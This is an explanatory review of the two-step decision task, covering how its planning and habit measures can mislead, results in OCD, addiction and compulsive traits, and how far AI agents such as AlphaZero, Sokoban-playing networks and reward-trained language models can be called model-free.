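Akam and colleagues ran most of these simulations on a simplified game. One screen gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swap from time to time. The clever learners won more often in this game than an ordinary model-free learner, so an animal with long training would have both the incentive and the experience to pick up their rules. The simplified game also causes a second error in the standard analysis. A learner that already strongly prefers the better first choice will mostly see common transitions with a reward and rare transitions without one. It then repeats its choice because of the older preference, but the analysis attributes the repeat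 to the last round and classifies it as planning. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction to the analysis solves this problem, but the correction doesn't help with the clever learners. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) also warns that changes in the task's structure can alter the pattern each strategy should produce.

*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015) reports that planning in the task normally suffers when people have something else to think about, but becomes automatic with practice. Akam and colleagues suggest that stored rules like those of the clever learners may play a part in that change. If so, a high w in a practised player could be a sign of habit. Matching human choices is also weak evidence about how a machine makes its own. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues argue this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026),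 based on experiments in which they gave the task to language models.

### Planning that looks model-free

Conversely, the standard analyses can misclassify pure planners as hybrids. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed this with two kinds of simulated players that only planned, but had mistaken ideas about the game. One kind believed that choosing a certain first character was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The other learned much more from outcomes after common transitions than after rare ones, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2.

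The arithmetic for the unequal learner shows why. Both screens start at 0.5, and the player has just chosen A. The planned advantage of A over B is 0.4 times the value of the pink screen minus that of the blue screen. A win after a common transition raises pink to 0.9, which gives A an advantage of 0.16. A win after a rare transition raises blue to only 0.6, which puts A behind by 0.04. The average of the two is an advantage of 0.06 for A after a win, and the same calculation gives a disadvantage of 0.06 after a loss. The model-free score is therefore positive, even though the player has no cached values for A and B.

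People might well discount rare transitions like this if they regard them as flukes. In a later article with almost the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare describe a two-stage task they had designed to study habits. Rewards had negative effects on participants' choices that neither kind of learning could explain. Feher da Silva and Hare decided that people had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions.

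The story made a large difference. With the original odds, the median w was 0.76 among 21 people who played a version about magic carpets and 0.79 among 24 who played one about spaceships. It was 0.27 among 206 people in a replication of the abstract game. The spaceship version also allowed a more direct check of whether cached values drove the effect of reward, because different opening displays could mean the same thing. If cached values were responsible, a win should mainly affect the next choice when the same display came up again. The effect was about as strong when the display was different, which Feher da Silva and Hare take as a sign that players had a wrong model of the task.

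A team in Madrid later ran the magic-carpet version with the same instructions, a preregistered plan and 59 people. These participants planned less than the original ones had, and seemed to combine planning with model-free learning. Excluding those who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. The team also tested another 59 people with each character always in the same place on the screen, so that a given choice always needed the same key. Reward then had a somewhat stronger effect on repetition, which would be expected if part of the model-free score comes from links between a picture and a movement. However, w hardly changed. Good instructions evidently increase planning, but they probably do not always eliminate model-free learning.

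Someone can also plan correctly but commit to both steps at once. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) gives the example of a player who decides in advance to press right and then left, whichever screen appears. If that sequence wins, the player has good reason to repeat both presses. The first press then looks model-free because it is analysed on its own, although the player evaluated the two presses as a pair.

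### Being told and finding out

Most studies explain the game to participants before it starts. *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) examines what people do without an explanation. The experiment used a simpler version of the game with circles on a screen, in which common transitions happened 80 percent of the time and the second step offered no choice. In the main version of the experiment, 67 healthy volunteers played without being told anything about the game's structure.

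At first the participants behaved like model-free learners, repeating choices that had been rewarded and showing no clear sensitivity to the transition. After three sessions of 300 rounds each, only 10 of the 67 showed statistically reliable signs of planning. The researchers then spent a few minutes explaining the structure to 41 of the remaining 57, but not to the other 16. In the fourth session, 21 of the 41 showed such signs, compared with 1 of the 16.

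Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key faster after a common transition (about 400 milliseconds) than after a rare one (about 510), so they had at least partly learned what to expect. They were not yet using this knowledge to choose, and time pressure doesn't seem to be the reason, because slowing the game down for another 20 people gave much the same result.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether these apparently model-free players were planning with a wrong model. They tried three such models, and each fitted the choices worse than the traditional models did. This counts against Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation as applied to people who have had no instructions, though those people could have misunderstood the game in other ways.

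*Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (2020) found a similar gap between what people knew about the task and what they used to choose. Their cursor movements suggested that they often knew exactly which screen was coming, even when they didn't use this knowledge in their first choices. The article proposes that they may have had no reason to use it, since it wouldn't have earned them more.

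That attitude would be sensible in the original game. Akam and colleagues tuned a simulated planner and a simulated model-free learner to play it as well as they could. The planner won 55.7 percent of rounds and the model-free learner 55.8 percent. Neither did significantly better than a player who made the first choice at random and learned only at the second. In the simplified game, the planner won 64.9 percent of rounds and the model-free learner 59.4 percent.

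People plan more when planning earns more reward. According to Donegan and colleagues, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) changed several features of the game to reward planning better, and players responded by planning more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, also conclude that how much people plan depends on the demands of the environment. A low w in the original version is therefore poor evidence that someone is unable to plan, because they may have reasonably decided not to, as cost-benefit theories of arbitration predict. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), neither patients with brain damage nor healthy people showed any planning in a two-step task, but a four-in-a-row game showed that damage to one frontal region impairs planning.

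### Do the scores predict habits?

Gillan and colleagues added a devaluation test to the two-step task. Ninety people played two interleaved games online, one for gold coins and one for silver, each coin worth 25 cents. Every choice cost one cent. After 200 rounds they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. They then played 20 more rounds, ten of each game, without seeing the results. A goal-directed player should stop paying to play for the worthless coins.

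On average, people made 3.4 more responses, out of a possible ten, in the game that still paid than in the other. This difference was about 1.3 responses larger for each standard deviation increase in their model-based score. The model-free score did not significantly predict the difference (p = 0.67). People who kept playing equally for both coins had shown no sign of planning in the earlier rounds.

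In the first experiment, the colour of the border told players which coin was at stake, so they could have worked out that playing was pointless without using anything they had learned about the characters. A second experiment, with 95 people, used a single game in which one screen paid gold and the other silver. For the last 50 rounds before the test, one screen paid 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so most players came to prefer the choice that led to the richer screen. Then the researchers made that screen's coins worthless. Again, the model-based score predicted who would change their choice and the model-free score did not (p = 0.70). Neither understanding of the instructions nor the strength of the devaluation explained the link. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014) had already found, in a smaller group, a connection between planning in the two-step task and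 a separate devaluation test.

The model-based score therefore measures something that carries over to the older test. The model-free score is harder to interpret, and Gillan and colleagues warn against reading too much into a null result. Habit may be everyone's default when planning doesn't override it, so that only differences in planning would show. Or model-free learning, as this task measures it, may have nothing to do with habits. The devaluation test may also have been poor at detecting habits, as de Wit and colleagues suspect such tests generally are. Two tests that both depend mainly on planning would produce this same pattern of results.

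### What a low w means

A low w means that correct planning explains relatively little of how someone chose in this game. The devaluation results suggest that such a person is also more likely than others to keep working for something worthless. But a low w does not show that the person has strong habits.

If the model-free part of the measure reflected habit, practice should increase it. But *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) found that practising the task did little to shift people towards either kind of control, and volunteers in a study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues moved slightly towards planning as they gained experience. The task may be poorly suited to detecting habit, because theories of habit are mostly about behaviour that has been rewarded reliably for a long time, whereas the odds in this task keep changing and people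 do it for only a session or a day.

The tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward doesn't behave like a habit either. In the first experiment by Gillan and colleagues, it was not reliably related to how people responded to devaluation. In the second, people who repeated their choices more were slightly better at abandoning the worthless coin. Among volunteers who were given an explanation of the circles game, repetition went up along with planning. A value-free habit strong enough to resist devaluation should have produced the opposite pattern.

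The estimate for any one person is also unreliable. Donegan and colleagues report that correlations between people's model-based scores on two occasions ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 in one study, and from about zero to 0.91 in another, depending on how the researchers analysed the data. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) proposes using reaction times as well as choices to make the estimates more reliable. Averages over large groups are less noisy, but they are just as open to the other explanations.

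Some of those explanations are easy to check. If explaining the rules raises a person's w, they probably lacked a usable model of the game. If higher stakes raise it, they could plan but hadn't thought it worthwhile. A person who understands the game, has good reason to plan and still chooses based on past reward is a better candidate for a habit. The next step would be to make the reward worthless and see whether they keep making the same choices.

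## Two-step results in OCD, addiction and compulsive traits

If compulsion comes from an imbalance between planning and habit, people with compulsive disorders should have a lower model-based weight, w, than other people. Voon and colleagues tested this in people with OCD, in people who had stopped using methamphetamine or alcohol within the past year, and in obese people with and without binge eating disorder. They compared each group with three times as many healthy volunteers of similar age and sex. Everyone played the standard 201 rounds for money.

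| Group | People | Average w | Average w of healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCD | 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Methamphetamine dependence | 22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Obesity with binge eating | 31 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Alcohol dependence | 30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The people with OCD, methamphetamine dependence and binge eating had a lower w than the volunteers they were compared with. The other two groups did not differ reliably from their volunteers. Binge eaters also had a lower w than obese people who did not binge eat, so obesity alone does not explain their result.

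These differences are modest. The gap of 0.09 in OCD is about 0.4 standard deviations. If w followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower w than a randomly chosen volunteer about 61 percent of the time. The three differences had p values between 0.029 and 0.044, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. Voon and colleagues called the pattern a bias towards learning habits, although they acknowledged that weaker planning could also produce it. Only the binge eaters had a stronger tendency to repeat their first choice regardless of what it had earned, which is the part of the model closest to a value-free habit.

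In the same study, among 33 other healthy volunteers, those with a higher w had more grey matter in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (a region just above the eyes), the lateral prefrontal cortex and the caudate. The volume of the putamen, which is associated with habits, was unrelated to w. Twenty obese people with binge eating had less grey matter in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and caudate than twenty without it, but these differences were no longer significant after controlling for w.

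This fits the idea that a low w reflects weak goal-directed control, but the samples were small and the pattern may not extend to OCD. Voon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with OCD had larger caudates than other people but did not differ reliably in the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Playing to win and playing not to lose

People with OCD usually perform compulsions to prevent harm, so a game about winning money may not capture their difficulties. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* (Voon, Baek and colleagues, 2015) therefore also tested a version in which players tried to avoid losing money.

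In the usual version, 48 patients had an average w of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for 96 healthy volunteers. This was only a partial replication, because the results for 30 of the patients came from the earlier study. Thirty patients and 53 volunteers played both versions. The patients planned more when money was at risk than when playing to win, and their w no longer differed significantly from the volunteers'. The volunteers planned about equally in both versions.

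People who were unable to plan should have done badly in both the gain and loss versions. The patients may have planned more in the loss version because they cared more about losses. Healthy volunteers also planned more when each win was worth £5 instead of £1. Practice may also explain the patients' improvement, because they always played for gains first. The researchers checked for an effect of order, but only in a separate group of 15 healthy people.

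Medication also complicates the comparison. In the game for gains, the average w was 0.20 among patients taking antidepressants and 0.26 among those who were not. Only the medicated patients differed significantly from healthy volunteers. The drugs may not be responsible, since patients were not randomly assigned to take them, and the earlier study had found no such difference. But medicated and unmedicated patients had similarly severe symptoms, so a difference in severity is less likely to explain the result.

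### Mixed results for alcohol

The theory has the weakest support in alcohol dependence. The patients tested by Voon and colleagues did not have a lower w on average, but those who had been abstinent for more weeks had a higher one. Planning may recover after people stop drinking, or people who plan better may stay abstinent longer. Testing each patient only once cannot show which explanation is right.

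In 2014 Miriam Sebold and colleagues found less planning in alcohol-dependent patients, but the difference weakened once they controlled for general cognitive performance. *No association of goal-directed and habitual control with alcohol consumption in young adults*, by Stephan Nebe and colleagues, reports the null result in its title. *Risk Factors for Addiction and Their Association with Model-Based Behavioral Control* found no sign of weak planning in adults whose fathers were alcohol-dependent, who might show it if it were an inherited risk for alcoholism.

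In *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of research on alcohol, Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have not found robust correlations between measures of habit and measures of compulsion.

### Compulsive traits across diagnoses

Weak goal-directed control might not be specific to compulsion. Researchers had reported it in social anxiety disorder and schizophrenia, and most people with OCD meet the criteria for another disorder at some point in their lives. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) measured symptoms rather than diagnoses in members of the general population, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

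In the first experiment, 548 people played the two-step game and answered questions about OCD, depression and anxiety. The model-based score was 14 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms. Depression and anxiety made no significant difference. In the second experiment, 1,413 people played the game and answered nine questionnaires. People with more symptoms of OCD, eating disorders, alcohol addiction or impulsivity had lower model-based scores. Depression, apathy and both kinds of anxiety made no significant difference.

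The nine questionnaires overlapped heavily, so the researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The 209 questions fell into three groups, which the researchers named "anxious-depression", "social withdrawal" and "compulsive behavior and intrusive thought". The compulsive group drew mainly on the questions about OCD, eating disorders and addiction. A score one standard deviation higher on this group was associated with a 17 percent lower model-based score, a larger effect than for any single questionnaire. The other two groups had no significant effect when tested alone. The analyses controlled for age, gender and IQ, and there was no sign of a threshold above which planning suddenly got worse.

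*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this also holds for patients, using 285 people with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. People with generalised anxiety worry excessively but don't usually have compulsions, so they are a better comparison group than healthy volunteers for ruling out distress as the explanation.

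In this sample, a higher compulsivity score predicted less planning (p = 0.003), but a diagnosis of OCD did not (p = 0.18). In an analysis that included both, the effect of diagnosis was close to zero. The link with compulsivity appeared again when 110 of the patients repeated the tests, on average more than a year later. Compulsive patients also did worse on tests of abstract reasoning and flexible thinking, so their difficulty was not limited to planning.

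The association is small even in the studies that support it most clearly. Donegan and colleagues used a correlation of 0.12, taken from the 2016 research, to decide how many people they needed for their smartphone game. A correlation of that size means that compulsivity accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in planning. Unreliable measurement probably hides part of the relationship. If the model-based score has a reliability of 0.45 and the symptom questionnaire 0.71, both of which are plausible from earlier research, the underlying correlation would be

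0.12 / √(0.45 × 0.71) ≈ 0.21

That still accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation. Donegan and colleagues found the same association in 1,451 users of their app, so it seems real, but nobody could tell from a person's w whether they have a compulsive disorder.

Lack of interest in the game may explain some of the link between compulsivity and reduced planning. In the 2016 research, people who said they disliked puzzles or complex problems planned less, which Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues attributed to their willingness to engage with the task. Those answers contributed little to the compulsivity dimension, though. Donegan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which larger rewards increased planning without changing its association with compulsivity. If compulsive people planned less only because they saw less reason to make an effort, we might expect larger rewards to narrow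 the gap.

### Little sign of stronger habits

None of the symptom questionnaires in the 2016 study predicted the model-free score. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues recognise that this alone is weak evidence against strong habits, because the score doesn't predict responses to devaluation either.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues used to measure flexible thinking, is more informative. People sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as matching colours, and the rule later changes without warning. Someone with unusually persistent habits should keep using the old rule. The more compulsive patients did not make significantly more of these errors, either at first or when they came back. They made more of other kinds of errors and took longer to discover the first rule, which suggests trouble working out how the task works.

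The study of gains and losses appears to contradict this. Voon, Baek and colleagues calculated separate strengths for planned and cached values, and found that patients playing for gains had weaker planning and stronger model-free learning. Patients with more severe compulsions also had higher model-free scores. But they calculated the two strengths as β × w and β × (1 − w), where β is how consistently a player follows the combined values. The strengths always add up to β, which was about the same in both groups, so a lower w made the model-free strength look higher, whatever had lowered it.

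In the smartphone game, more compulsive people had lower scores for both model-based and model-free learning. They were also worse at hitting the target diamonds. Inattention might cause both results, but overly strong habits would not.

Deserno and Hauser (2020), in *Beyond a Cognitive Dichotomy*, point out that w could be low for different reasons in different disorders. Players also learn to repeat a rewarded movement, such as pressing the left key, even when the key has nothing to do with the reward, and those who do this more tend to plan less. Deserno and Hauser suggest that people with OCD may be prone to repeating movements, while people with an addiction may be drawn to particular things, such as a drink, whichever hand they use to reach it. They propose reanalysing existing data to test this.

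### An uncertain map of the task

Planning requires knowing which choice leads where. Someone who knows this poorly will plan badly or avoid planning, even if their habits are no stronger than anyone else's. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in 192 people who played the game while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG).

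The players chose rockets that usually flew to one planet and occasionally to another. After an unexpected landing, they took about 90 milliseconds longer to make their next choice. More compulsive players slowed down less. Seow and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from the 1,413 people in the 2016 research.

The EEG recordings gave a similar result. Alpha waves, a rhythm of roughly 9 to 13 cycles per second, weaken during mental effort. They weakened more after unexpected landings than after expected ones, especially in people who planned more. This difference was smaller in more compulsive players during the first second after the planet appeared. The P300, another brain signal that usually responds to surprise, was unrelated to planning or compulsivity.

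In the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, volunteers slowed down after rare transitions well before most of them showed any sign of planning. Slowing therefore seems to reflect knowledge of the transitions that people can have without using it. Compulsive people slow down less, which suggests that their knowledge is weaker, though inattention could also explain it. Seow and colleagues don't rule out that compulsive people also have difficulty using the knowledge, because compulsive players had weaker theta waves over the front of the head while making their first choice, and researchers treat those waves as a sign of cognitive control.

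Sirichat Sookud, Toby Wise and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the map directly in *Impaired goal-directed planning in transdiagnostic compulsivity is explained by uncertainty*. In their game, described in King's College London's *Compulsive traits linked to uncertainty over future plans* (2026), players fired pink or purple balls at aliens from a cannon. They chose between two containers with different mixtures of the two colours. Some balls exploded before reaching the target, and the risk depended on the colour. To do well, players had to learn which colour was currently safer and how the contents of the two containers were related.

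In a study of 551 people and a preregistered replication with 1,322, those with more compulsive traits learned the task's structure more slowly and ended up less certain about it. This uncertainty statistically accounted for at least part of the link between compulsive symptoms and weak planning. Sookud interprets this to mean that compulsive people can plan but rely on habit because they feel less sure how their actions will turn out.

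The word "feel" may go too far, because the researchers inferred the uncertainty by fitting a model to people's choices. Seow and colleagues cite other experiments in which highly compulsive people were overconfident, so a person's map can be unreliable without their knowing it.

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, it is sensible to rely less on planning when the model of the task is uncertain. Suppose planned and cached values are weighted in inverse proportion to their variance. If the planned value has twice the variance of the cached value, w is 1/3, close to the average for healthy volunteers in the first study. At three times the variance, w falls to 1/4, close to the average for people with OCD. The cached values and the arbitration are the same in both cases. An artificial agent with this problem would need a better model of its task, and weakening its learned responses would not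 fix the fault.

Uncertainty about where each choice leads is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Donegan and colleagues' smartphone game showed both containers with the coloured balls inside, so players did not have to learn or remember where each choice led. More compulsive people still planned less. They may have been unsure which colour of ball was currently working, or had trouble using information in front of them. The shock experiment described earlier points towards the second possibility, since patients with OCD kept pressing a pedal even though they knew as well as anyone what each warning meant.

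### Choosing the wrong kind of control

Another possibility is that both planning and learned responses work, but the brain relies on the wrong one for the situation. Ruan, Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Impairment of arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, tested this with a longer game in which players made two choices in a row to reach coins of different colours. In some rounds every colour counted, so players could do well enough by repeating choices that had paid well before. In other rounds only one colour counted, and it could change from round to round, so players had to plan a route to it. These rounds resemble a brief devaluation test because all the other coins become worthless.

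Ruan and colleagues compared 30 patients with OCD with the healthy volunteers who had the most and the fewest obsessive-compulsive symptoms, about 30 people in each group. In the rounds that required planning, the planning model explained 53 percent of patients' choices better than the model-free model, compared with 62 percent for volunteers with many symptoms and 64 percent for those with few. In the easier rounds, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they planned, but patients alternated between the two strategies more often, in 51 percent of rounds compared with 44 percent for volunteers with few symptoms. Volunteers with many symptoms alternated almost as often as patients.

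Ruan and colleagues conclude that arbitration is impaired, but poor planning alone could explain the first result. People with a poor map of the game would look least like planners in the rounds that required a good one. Frequent alternation is more direct evidence, but random errors could also produce it, because the researchers counted a switch whenever the better-fitting model changed from one round to the next. The patients also made fewer of the best possible choices in the easier rounds than volunteers with few symptoms. All the patients were taking medication, and the study did not measure IQ or working memory.

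Separating these explanations would require testing patients on a task whose structure they demonstrably know, and varying how much reward they gain by using that knowledge to plan. If they still did not plan more when planning earned more reward, faulty arbitration would be a more convincing explanation.

### Cause or consequence

Most of these studies tested people once, so weak planning could cause compulsive behaviour, result from it, or be a sign of some other problem. One reason to doubt a simple causal link is that older people in the 2016 online samples planned less than younger people but reported fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires.

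Seow and colleagues cite research showing that the deficit has a developmental course, which would be hard to explain if long illness alone caused it. Evidence from families is less clear. *Fronto-striatal structures related with model-based control as an endophenotype for obsessive–compulsive disorder* compared 32 patients with 27 unaffected siblings and 31 healthy volunteers. One analysis, designed to detect a gradient, found the strongest shift towards model-free control in patients, with siblings in between. Less specific tests found no such shift in the patients. Judged by reaction times, the siblings appeared to plan more than the healthy volunteers, the opposite of what would be expected if the weakness were inherited.

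Sookud, Wise and colleagues followed some of their players over time, 385 for three months and 326 for a year. Behaviour in the game was fairly stable, but it did not predict whether symptoms would improve or worsen. The researchers suggest that an uncertain map of the game may reflect a lasting vulnerability. The stability fits that idea, but a vulnerability should eventually predict who becomes ill. A year may be too short to show this in the general population.

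Studies of drinking offer some evidence that planning matters outside the laboratory. Deserno and Hauser cite a 2017 study by Sebold and colleagues in which relapse among alcohol-dependent patients was related to the combination of their planning and the effects they expected from alcohol. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports that goal-directed behaviour in the two-step task helped predict how much people's intentions about drinking affected their daily lives. Planning may therefore matter most when someone already has a reason to drink or a resolution not to, which would help explain why simple comparisons between drinkers and other people have given mixed results.

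If weak planning maintained compulsions, we might expect successful treatment to improve planning. *The effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors on brain functional networks* followed 17 patients with OCD through 16 weeks of treatment with a common type of antidepressant. Their symptoms fell by about 30 percent on average. They also became more efficient at the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves, but so did 21 healthy volunteers who took the test twice without treatment. The patients remained slower and less efficient than the volunteers.

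The puzzle results suggest that compulsions can become less severe while a person's planning remains worse than that of healthy people. They can't show whether treatment raises w, because the puzzle does not measure the balance between planning and model-free learning.

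## How far present AI agents are model-free

In AI research, "model-free" can refer to how an agent learned, what it knows, or how it acts on a given occasion, and an agent can be model-free in one of these senses but not another. For example, someone who learned their way around a city by trial and error may later be able to draw a map of it, and may still drive to work without thinking about the route.

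Training is model-free if it adjusts the agent according to the rewards its actions earned, without a model that predicts the results of actions. The trained policy, the rule for choosing actions that training produces, is model-free if it contains no knowledge of what leads to what. A single decision is model-free if the agent acts without working out the consequences, even if it knows enough to do so.

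The overtrained rats described earlier knew what the lever produced but did not use that knowledge, so their decisions were model-free although their policy was not. Whether an AI agent is prone to habit depends mostly on how it makes decisions, which is hard to infer from the algorithm that trained it.

### Search that trains a network

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a search, and *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) calls it a hybrid algorithm. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search then tries out continuations one at a time, each time starting with the move that has the highest score:

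score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average result of the continuations that began with that move, and P is the probability the network gave it. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it tried most often.

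The search usually improves on the network's proposals because it concentrates on the moves with the highest estimated values, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. This improvement makes the search result a useful training target, according to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such programs. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of tries that the search gave each move, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the search result as "distilled back" into the network, which then guides the next search.

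AlphaZero's training resembles habit formation by design, since slow deliberation trains a quick response. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain might similarly use planned values to train cached ones. The network's move probabilities are the part most like a value-free habit, because they are trained on the search's choices and not directly on winning. Its estimate of the winner is closer to a cached value. Unlike a value-free habit, which grows stronger with every repetition, the network learns only from choices that the search has just re-examined.

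The search can also correct the network when a learned response is out of date. Suppose that after long training the network gives option A a probability of 94 percent and option B 6 percent. The goal then changes, as in the earlier example, so that A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.6. With c at 1 and untried options valued at 0, a search that uses the new values tries A 15 times before it first tries B. B then scores higher, and by the 31st try the search has tried B more often than A. A search of 10 tries would therefore choose A, while a search of 50 would try B 35 times and choose it.

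If training continued, the search would also start to correct the network, because the new target for B would be 35 out of 50, or 70 percent. If training had ended, the search would have to override the network at every decision, and a shorter search might fail to.

Even a long search scores unfinished games with the network's old estimates. These may be slow to change because each game supplies only one result to learn them from, while it supplies a new target for the move probabilities at every turn. MuZero, a later program, has a further weakness because it starts without the rules and has to learn its own model of the game, including which actions earn rewards. If the goal changed and that model did not, MuZero would still plan towards the old rewards.

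*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, tested how much the network had learned from search by comparing its play with and without search in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The network played better with search throughout training, so search was still improving its choices even late in training.

### Planning without a separate search

Model-free training can also produce behaviour that looks like planning in a network with no search procedure. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. At each step, this one received its previous action and the reward that followed. After training, the researchers froze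 the network's weights so that the algorithm could no longer change them.

The network went on learning within each game, because its activity kept track of recent results. Its choices had the pattern expected of a planner. A planner's prediction errors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the network's prediction errors, while a model-free learner's accounted for almost none.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier account of this research, was more cautious and mentioned the objection by Akam and colleagues that stored rules can produce the same pattern. The transition odds stayed the same in that version of the experiment, so the network could have learned such rules. Wang and colleagues later examined the influence of several previous rounds and ruled out one model-free explanation, but a learner that tracks which screen is currently better would probably have passed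 that check too. The experiment shows that a model-free algorithm can produce behaviour that the standard analysis counts as planning, but it does not show that the network plans.

Stronger evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a trained network that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the game. The paper counts the network as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

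The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes abandoned one that was blocked.

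Bush and colleagues then altered these plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long one. When they altered the player's planned path, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. When they altered a box's planned path, the box took the long route in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

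The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses around when the plans became readable. This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, at least in this puzzle.

The planner's goal was fixed, however. The network could adapt its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, but training had always rewarded it for putting boxes on targets. Its only input was the board, so nobody could tell it that a target had lost its value. An agent like this could be very flexible about how it reaches its goal yet unable to respond to a change in the goal without more training.

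### Agents that must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any sufficiently competent agent that can pursue many different goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever algorithm trained it.

The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as reaching one place and then another. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate is at most

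√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which alternative it pursues. A competent agent favours the alternative with the better chance of success, so the observer can estimate the probabilities from enough of these choices. If a transition happens 70 percent of the time, as in the two-step task, and the agent's δ is 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.22 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with up to 101.

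The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, because they can choose perfectly without learning these probabilities. The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees the whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption.

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have a model and not use it, just as most volunteers in the study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues had knowledge that they did not use to make their choices. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one.

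In the experiments that accompany the theorem, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could still recover an accurate model of the world from its choices. An agent can therefore contain a good model of its world and still perform badly on particular goals.

### Rewards and written reasoning in language models

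Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. They then train it further by reward, for instance for answers that people prefer or code that passes its tests. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and two of four attempts pass, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other two less likely. If all four pass, every reward equals the average, so the behaviour doesn't change.

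This training is model-free because it strengthens whatever preceded a reward without using a model of why it worked. But it does not have to store a value for each action. The reward changes how likely the language model is to respond in a certain way, and the reward's numerical value can then be discarded. A trained response in a language model is therefore only loosely comparable to a cached value.

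Training may also strengthen reasoning. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was trained mainly by reward and came to correct itself in its written reasoning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of how this could happen. It treats a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not the world. In this theory, reward favours a thought if it makes a better action more likely afterwards. Thinking selects among ways of acting the agent has already learned, and each thought can work like a step of improvement before the agent acts.

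A user might ask a coding agent to leave one test failing. Training has probably taught the agent both to fix failing tests and to follow instructions. If the agent writes that the user wants this test left alone, those words enter its context and make it more likely to follow the instruction. In that case, reasoning corrects the trained response, much as search can correct AlphaZero's network.

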